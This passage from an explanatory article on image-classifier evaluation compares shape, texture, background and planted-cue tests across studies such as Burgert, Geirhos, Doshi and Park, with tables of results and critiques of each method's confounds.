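| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
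| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered scores the most for people and for every model. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Training matters at least as much as architecture. The modern training recipe more than doubled the ResNet50's score on images without local shape and brought it close to the ViT's. CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 were as fragile as the basic ResNet50, so a newer design doesn't guarantee the improvement.

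Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%, which treats a loss of confidence as an error. With the ordinary argmax rule, the basic ResNet50 keeps 36% rather than 28% of its accuracy when local shape is removed, though this is still its lowest score.

A more serious problem is that the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. A network that relied equally on both should therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Patch shuffling gets a perfect score for preserving texture on the same measures, but any increase in fine detail counts as perfect preservation, so the score doesn't reflect what the false edges add.

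The 6 × 6 shuffle can also disrupt a network that looks only at small patches. On a 224 × 224 picture, 97% of the 33-pixel windows such a network could examine would contain a block border, compared with 34% of the 9-pixel windows. The basic ResNet50's collapse is therefore compatible with the BagNet results. Some of the disagreement is about whether to call a pattern 10 to 40 pixels wide a texture or a local shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape.

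The number of classes also matters. When Burgert and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy after the bilateral filter and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of classes, but the 38% loss after the bilateral filter shows that classification still depended partly on texture. Zebras, stone walls and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

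### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests on five datasets from each of three fields, using a ResNet50 throughout. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the scores as

(altered accuracy − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy),

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means no loss. A network that falls from 90% to 50% on a two-class task scores 0, although it still gives half of the answers correctly.

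On ordinary photographs, the networks again depended most on local shape. On medical images they tended to depend on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. On aerial and satellite images, reducing texture hurt performance more than it did on the other two kinds of image, probably because classes such as farmland and housing look like textures from above. A tester therefore can't assume that an ImageNet result applies to digits or other kinds of image.

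### Why forced choice and suppression can disagree

Cue-conflict images test which cue a classifier follows when two cues point to different classes. Suppressing a cue instead tests how well the classifier does with the cues that are left. A classifier can strongly favor a cue in the first test and still classify well without it in the second.

Suppose a network gives each class 2 points if its shape is present and 3 points if its texture is present. On an ordinary cat, "cat" scores 5 and everything else scores 0. A cat in elephant skin gives "cat" 2 points and "elephant" 3, so the network always picks the texture's class when the cues conflict and has a shape bias of zero. If a tester removes the texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0, and if the tester removes the shape instead, it wins by 3 to 0. Suppressing either cue alone leaves the network's answer unchanged,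 so a suppression test would show no reliance on either one.

The result changes if a constant bias gives one class, say "dog", 4 points on every image. The network still classifies intact cats correctly, by 5 to 4, but removing either cue now changes its output to "dog". Suppression tests then show total reliance on both cues, although the network weights them as before. The network also classifies the cat in elephant skin as "dog", a response that the shape-bias measure excludes.

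The results from Geirhos and colleagues and from Burgert and colleagues can therefore both be true of the same ResNet-50. Neither method measures how well a classifier recognises global shape. People can recognise an object by its outline, yet they kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so a small loss of accuracy after that shuffle doesn't mean a network lacks that ability.

### Changing only the test images

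Wolff and Wolff (2022) directly tested the complaint about the background in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They edited the cue-conflict images and tested them on one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 without changing its weights. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Cue-conflict images | Shape bias (%) | Answers matching either cue (%) | Shape answers, share of all images (%) |
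| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14 |
| Landscape as background | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32 |
| Blank background | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44 |
| Blank background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50 |
| Blank background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38 |

Blanking the background was enough to turn a texture bias into a shape bias. Shrinking the object increased the effect, as Wolff and Wolff had predicted, because halving an object's width leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its outline. A blank background also makes the outline stand out more, so the change isn't due only to the missing texture. The landscape background reduces this problem, and with it the network still gave more shape answers than texture answers.

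The last row shows a weakness of shape bias as a measure. It rose even though shape answers fell from 50% to 38% of all images, because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial images in which colours, shapes and textures each predicted the class. The networks relied more on whichever feature covered more pixels, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed this reliance. With size controlled, no type of feature had a clear advantage. The images were simple figures on black backgrounds, so the result may not carry over to photographs, but it is a good reason to report how much of a test image each feature occupies.

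In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found that removing the background texture raised the shape bias across 86 models. The increase was about as large as that from training on stylized images.

### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, a network learns from slightly altered images, with the alterations chosen at every step to cause as much error as possible. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on intact images, the comparison also includes a deliberately undertrained ordinary network. The shuffled columns cover only the images that each network classified correctly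 when intact.

| Network | Intact (%) | 2 × 2 (%) | 4 × 4 (%) | 8 × 8 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 10.8 |
| Undertrained | 69.0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 1/255 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 66.4 | 58.1 | 20.1 | 7.7 |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the strongly adversarial network scored 31 points below the ordinary one. The undertrained network scored 18 points below the ordinary one without any adversarial training, so the remaining 13 points are a fairer estimate of the effect of adversarial training. On the 8 × 8 grid, all four networks did badly, so a test using only that grid would not have shown the difference.

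Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Their other tests mostly support this. When they pushed nearly every pixel to its minimum or maximum value, which erases much of the texture but keeps the contours, the network with strong adversarial training kept 52% of its correct answers, compared with 20% for the ordinary network.

Sensitivity to patch shuffling could come from relying on the rough layout of light and dark areas rather than on shape. A network that did this would do well on images filtered to leave only broad, low-frequency patterns and badly on shuffled ones, whether or not it recognised any outline. An adversarially trained network kept 71% of its correct answers on the filtered images, while the ordinary network kept 16%.

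### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a classifier can pass only by responding to how the pieces of an image are arranged. Each visual anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another.

They made the pieces with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the pieces in the wolf order and once with them in the elephant order. The procedure then rearranges the second estimate into the wolf order and adds it to the first. Each step therefore makes the same pieces look more like a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. They included black paint on a grey background in every prompt to keep the surfaces alike.

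There are 72 pairs and nine possible animals. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignores the order of the pieces scores zero, because it gives both pictures the same label, which can be right for at most one of them. A classifier that always predicts the same class also scores zero.

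A high score on the anagram test means that the classifier correctly gave different labels to two arrangements of the same pieces. False edges, unfamiliar images and untrained weights can only make the test harder to pass. Patch shuffling can't provide this kind of evidence, because it measures a loss of accuracy, which those problems can also cause.

| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Configural Shape Score (%) |
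| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 41.4 | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The ordinary ViT and SigLIP have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved 56 of the 72 pairs and the ViT solved 17. A standard ResNet-50 solved 12. With so few pairs, differences of a few points mean little. However, Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the scores correlated at 0.99 with the originals.

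Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised the shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. This weakens the claim that adversarially trained networks recognise global shape. They may depend less on texture without being better at combining the parts of an object.

The pieces meet along different borders in the two arrangements, so a classifier might tell the animals apart from small patterns at the joins. The BagNets' very low scores suggest that such patterns aren't enough. Tests on DINOv2, a transformer that divides its input into small patches and passes information between them, support this. When Doshi and colleagues let patches in a middle layer exchange information only with their nearest neighbours, the score dropped sharply. Blocking only the exchange between nearest neighbours made little difference. The model therefore depends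 on information from well beyond each join, though it might still combine a few distinctive parts without using the whole outline.

A low score is harder to interpret because the anagrams look like paintings, and a model trained on ImageNet photographs may have seen fewer paintings than one trained on captioned pictures from many sources. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can label individual anagram pictures correctly, so the style alone doesn't make them fail.

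The two inputs also don't match exactly in ink or norm, because Doshi and colleagues cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels a side before testing. This removes 23% of the pixels, a different set in each arrangement. Resizing the pictures instead would keep all of the pieces but blend pixels slightly at the joins.

A tester can build pairs of digit images with exactly the same pixel values in different positions. Starting with a 3 and a 5, the tester ranks the 5's pixel positions from most to least ink, then puts the 3's darkest pixel value in the top-ranked position, its next darkest in the second, and so on. If the 3 has more inked pixels than the 5, the extra ones go next to the stroke. The new image looks like a 5 but has the 3's histogram, total ink and norm. A classifier that uses only magnitude must give the 3 and the new image the same label, so it can't get both right. A classifier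 that labels both correctly is using the arrangement of the ink, although it may be relying on where the ink usually lies rather than on the contours.

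## Checking the verdict with planted and isolated cues

Most of the tests so far remove something from an image, such as its shape, and measure what the classifier can still do. Two other designs test the suspected cue directly. An isolated-cue test shows a classifier only the part of an image that should carry no information about the class. A planted-cue test adds a known shortcut to the training images, then removes it or makes it contradict the label.

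Agreement among different test designs is stronger evidence than repeated success with one design, because different designs fail for different reasons. Shuffled images and Gaussian noise can give misleading results in the same way, since both are unlike anything in the training data. Isolated-cue tests usually avoid this problem by training a new network on the altered images, but the new network may not work like the original. Planted-cue tests can use nearly normal images, but the planted cue is often far stronger than any natural one.

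### Blank corners and shuffled tiles

Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, ran isolated-cue tests on six image collections. One test trained a VGG16 network on a 20 × 20 pixel square from the top left corner of every image, where there is usually only background. The other trained VGG16 on images cut into tiles 1, 16 or 32 pixels wide and randomly rearranged. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. "Chance" is one divided by the number of classes.

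| Collection | Test images | Chance | Whole image | Corner | 1-pixel tiles | 16-pixel tiles | 32-pixel tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 1,904 | 10 | 59 | 17 | 10 | 28.4 | 30.3 |
| Natural images (photographs) | 709 | 14.3 | 85 | 27.6 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 38.8 |
| CT scans of lungs | 224 | 25 | 70 | 44 | 38 | 44 | 42 |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 140 | 5 | 100 | 27.8 | 20 | about 13 | 10 |
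| Yale Faces | 90 | 6.7 | 70 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 9 | 13.3 |
| Caltech 20 (mixed images) | 368 | 5 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 8.1 |

Every network trained on corners beat chance. Erukude attributes this to traces that image collection leaves in the background, for instance when people photograph every view of an object in one session under the same lighting. In ordinary photographs, a corner may also contain real context, such as the sky behind an aeroplane.

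The tile results are weaker evidence of a background cue, because the tiles still include the object. Single-pixel tiles keep the object's brightness and colours, so the 20% accuracy on COIL-20 may only mean that some objects are darker than others. Larger tiles also keep texture, which probably explains why accuracy on Imagenette rose from 10% to about 30%.

On Natural images and COIL-20, accuracy was highest with single-pixel tiles. An image made of 32-pixel tiles contains the same pixel values and more of the original structure, so the best possible classifier could not do worse on it than on single-pixel tiles. The difference must come from training or chance. Similarly, the 10% accuracy on Imagenette doesn't prove that pixel values carry no information about its classes, because VGG16 may have failed to learn it.

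Small test sets add to the uncertainty. On Yale Faces, 9% is 8 correct answers out of 90, and guessing would give 6. The chance figures also assume that all classes are equally common. If they aren't, a network could beat those figures by always predicting the most common class.

Copies of the same image can also inflate the score. Erukude enlarged Yale Faces from 165 to 495 images by adding flipped copies. A flip doesn't change the pixel values, so a photograph and its flipped copy have the same histogram even after a full shuffle. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, a network could recognise the photograph without recognising the person. All copies of an image should therefore go into the same set.

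Erukude also tried to separate context from background traces with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail. Corner accuracy fell on both collections of photographs but rose from 44% to 56% on CT scans and from 27.8% to 31.4% on COIL-20. Erukude interprets these increases as a sign of hidden background traces. But the increase on COIL-20 was only five images, and accuracy fell on Yale Faces, which also came from a controlled setting, so the method needs testing on larger collections.

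### Information in the dataset and its use by the model

Above-chance accuracy on corners shows that corners carry information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The 17% and the 59% on Imagenette come from two different networks, and the second may not use the corners at all.

To check whether a network trained on whole images uses their corners, a tester can freeze it and paste corners from other classes onto intact test images. Pasting adds edges that could also change the network's answer, so a control set should receive corners from different images of the same class. If the network changes its answer more often when the corner comes from another class, it is using the corner.

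Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested both frozen and retrained networks. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. They compared these pixels with a random 5%. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

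| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, frozen | Selected 5%, retrained | Random 5%, frozen | Random 5%, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 10.1 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 |

Four people shown 100 of the selected-pixel images named only 19.2% correctly. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on a selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for one trained on whole images. The pixels Inception v3 needed were often near the picture's border. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table.

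Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the patterns are valid statistics of the benchmark, because the same patterns also predict the class of test images. High test accuracy therefore can't reveal the problem.

However, the retrained networks' scores on selected pixels probably overstate how much those pixels' values reveal. The selection depends on the original network's answer to the whole picture, so the positions of the selected pixels can reveal that answer. If the procedure always kept the top left pixel of a cat picture and the bottom right pixel of a dog picture, a new network could tell them apart without using the pixels' colours. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the predicted class instead of the true one, which avoids revealing the true label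 for pictures the network got wrong. But the prediction was correct for more than 92% of pictures, so the positions could still reveal the true label for most of them.

Random selection doesn't have this flaw. Networks retrained on images with only a random 5% of the pixels reached about 50% accuracy, while the frozen networks scored 10% on the same kind of image, which is the rate for guessing. A network can therefore do no better than guessing on altered images that still contain plenty of information about the class.

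The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained the same way reached 25.8% on them.

### Chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out

In early 2020, several studies reported networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, one with 98% accuracy. Most took all their COVID-19 images from a single public repository and the other images from elsewhere, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from.

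Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a classifier could identify the source of an X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, blacked out a central square 300 pixels wide, and trained AlexNet to identify which of four collections the image came from.

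The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image from one collection above a random image from another, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUCs for the six pairs of collections ranged from 0.928 to 0.999.

One collection had visibly higher contrast than the others, so input magnitude was a possible cue. In another run, Maguolo and Nanni evened out the contrast, cropped the top and bottom of each image and used a 240-pixel square. The AUCs still ranged from 0.921 to 0.997, so contrast was probably not the only cue.

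They also trained networks to separate the COVID-19 repository from two of the other collections, then tested them on the repository and the remaining collection. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, so what the networks had learned about two collections didn't carry over to a third. The lowest value came from a collection of children's X-rays, which the networks tended to rank as more likely to be COVID-19 than the repository's own images.

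These results cast doubt on any accuracy obtained by merging the collections. They can't show that a particular published network ignored the lungs, because that would require testing the network itself.

### Planted noise, pixels and patches

Experimenters who plant a cue themselves know what a network could have learned from it. The table shows the expected accuracies of three idealised classifiers with ten equally common classes, assuming object recognition alone gives 90%.

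| What the classifier uses | Cue matches the label (%) | Cue absent (%) | Cue from another class (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the object | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the cue | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| The cue if present, otherwise the object | 100 | 90 | 0 |

Testing without the cue separates the last two classifiers, which look the same when it is present. An accuracy of zero is also more informative than 10%, because a classifier that predicts the same class for every image can't score zero on a balanced test set.

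In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) added a different fixed noise pattern to each class of CIFAR-10. In the most extreme version, they changed only one of 50,176 pixels. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 classified images almost perfectly when the pattern matched the class. The networks scored zero when the patterns were swapped and fell to chance when there was no pattern, as expected from networks that use only the cue.

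Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, made the cues less regular by drawing a new pattern for each image from a distribution that depended on the class. The networks were again nearly perfect with the matching cue and mostly close to chance without it. Earlier training on ordinary pictures didn't stop them from relying on the cue. A VGG-16 that had reached almost 90% on unaltered CIFAR-10 was trained further on images with a predictive pixel. It then scored 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when there was no pixel.

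Making the cue less reliable improved accuracy on images without it. When only 90% of the training images contained the pixel, this accuracy was about 70%, because the network could classify the remaining 10% only by learning something about the objects.

One of the Bristol noise patterns was in effect a planted brightness cue. It shifted every pixel by a class-dependent amount between −50 and 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, plus random noise of up to 4 either way. But average brightness alone could hardly have given near-perfect accuracy, because ten evenly spaced shifts would be only about 11 levels apart, and the average brightness of photographs varies by much more than that.

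The networks may have used the darkest pixels instead. Malhotra and colleagues had first reduced the contrast, which turned black into a grey level of about 13. With a shift of 30, no pixel can be darker than about 39. A network can therefore learn any of several rules from a planted brightness cue, and the tester has to check which one it learned.

The networks did worse when this noise pattern was absent than when it came from the wrong class. They had first trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but every CIFAR-10 image they later trained on contained the pattern, so they may have come to depend on its presence.

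*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares architectures using a planted cue. Suhail and Sethi put a white 4 × 4 patch in a different position for each class of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. All the networks were nearly perfect with the patch and much less accurate without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between. Higher learning rates and longer training increased the reliance on the patch.

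A later version of the work added an intensity cue, in which the brightness of one region depends on the class. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, report that vision transformers without positional encodings almost entirely ignored ordinary image features when a shortcut was present. Without these encodings, which mark where each piece of the image belongs, a transformer treats the pieces as an unordered set, so brightness should be easier for it to use than position. Brightening one region also raises total ink, so the intensity cue alone can't show whether a network uses the region's brightness or the total.

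A tint over the whole image is closer to a planted magnitude cue. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes training transformers on photographs with a different tint for each of 100 classes, then testing them on untinted photographs. A tint changes the average of each colour channel, and it remains after a pixel shuffle that keeps each pixel's three colour values together.

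### How reliable the planted cue is

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often a planted texture matched the class. Their simplest task had four shapes and four textures, and the label was always the shape. The first two rows of the table are for the same small convolutional network with different training histories.

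| Network and training | Accuracy, cues match | Accuracy, cues conflict | Texture's class chosen in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN, highly predictive texture | 0.894 | 0.056 | 0.879 |
| Small CNN, random textures first | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.102 |
| Small transformer, highly predictive texture | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.937 |

The two small CNNs would score within two percentage points of each other on an ordinary test set, where the cues match. But when the cues conflict, one nearly always follows the texture and the other usually follows the shape. The score of 0.056 is well below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

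Unlike cue-conflict photographs made by style transfer, this design controls how much the texture reveals during training. If the texture matches the label with probability p and the K classes are equally common, the texture carries

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

bits of information about the label. Park and colleagues varied p in a task with ten handwritten digits whose strokes had a texture. They trained a simple classifier on top of ten fixed image representations, including raw pixels and frozen networks. The table gives the averages, with the information calculated from the formula.

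| p | Information (bits) | Accuracy, cues match | Accuracy, cues conflict | Texture's class chosen in conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

Accuracy on matching cues rose as accuracy on conflicting cues fell, so the classifiers that scored highest on an ordinary test relied most on the shortcut. At p = 0.75, the classifiers still predicted the digit's class slightly more often than the texture's. They almost completely stopped using the digit only when the texture always indicated the correct class.

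A similar experiment with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs shows why a conflict test isn't enough. Classifiers trained with p = 1 scored 0.114 when the texture and the object conflicted, but 0.356 when Park and colleagues removed the texture. The classifiers could still recognise some objects, although they usually followed the texture when it was there.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on these photographs. After early training with p = 0.10, accuracy on conflicting cues was 0.305, but one more pass through training data with a highly predictive texture reduced it to 0.047. Test results from before fine-tuning may therefore not apply to the final model.

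### Calibrating the probes with a known norm reader

A planted cue can also check the shuffling and noise tests. If a network is trained so that it can succeed only by reading input magnitude, the tests should detect that reliance. The planted-cue studies above tested networks, not other probes, so the procedure below is a recommendation. The closest precedent is the closure study, in which Kim and colleagues first tried their measure on small networks whose rules they knew.

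With MNIST, the tester can assign each digit at random to class A, B or C and rescale its pixels to give it a norm of 3, 5 or 7 respectively. Because the assignment is random, the digit's shape carries no information about its class. Most digits' pixels stay in the valid range at these norms, since an image with 50 fully inked pixels already has a norm of 7.1.

Total ink is a poor substitute for the norm in this task. An image with k equally inked pixels and norm r has total ink r√k. A class B image with 150 inked pixels therefore has 61 units of ink, while a class C image with 50 has only 49, even though its norm is larger. A network that separates the classes almost perfectly must be measuring something closer to the norm.

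The calibration network should have the same architecture and preprocessing as the network under test. If the preprocessing standardises each image, it removes the planted cue, and the calibration network will perform no better than guessing.

The tester then shuffles the rescaled digits and makes noise with norms from 3 to 7. In the invented example from the section on reaching a verdict, the network's kappa after shuffling was 0.52. If ten calibration networks have kappas of about 0.55, 0.52 is typical of a norm reader of this design. If their kappas are all above 0.95, the network under test probably uses something besides the norm.

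A second set of networks can train on the same rescaled images but with the digits as labels. The norm is unrelated to these labels, so the networks have to use something else. Suppose the predictions on noise follow the norm in nine of ten networks trained to use the norm and in one of ten trained on the digits. Finding this pattern in the network under test then multiplies the odds that it uses magnitude by about nine. Ten networks of each kind give only a rough estimate of these rates, but that is better than assuming them.

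A calibration network with nearly perfect accuracy may be much easier to detect than a weak classifier. For a fairer comparison, the tester can let the norms of the three classes overlap until the best norm rule is about as accurate as the network under test. The tester can also keep the digit labels and let the norm match them with probability p, as Park and colleagues did with texture. Repeating the probes at several values of p would show how much a network must rely on the norm before the probes detect it.

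The norm readers may also measure magnitude differently from the network under test, because they learn from digits that differ in brightness, whereas ordinary digits differ mainly in how many pixels have ink. To cover this case, the tester can train another set of networks on randomly labelled digits whose norms vary because their strokes differ in thickness.
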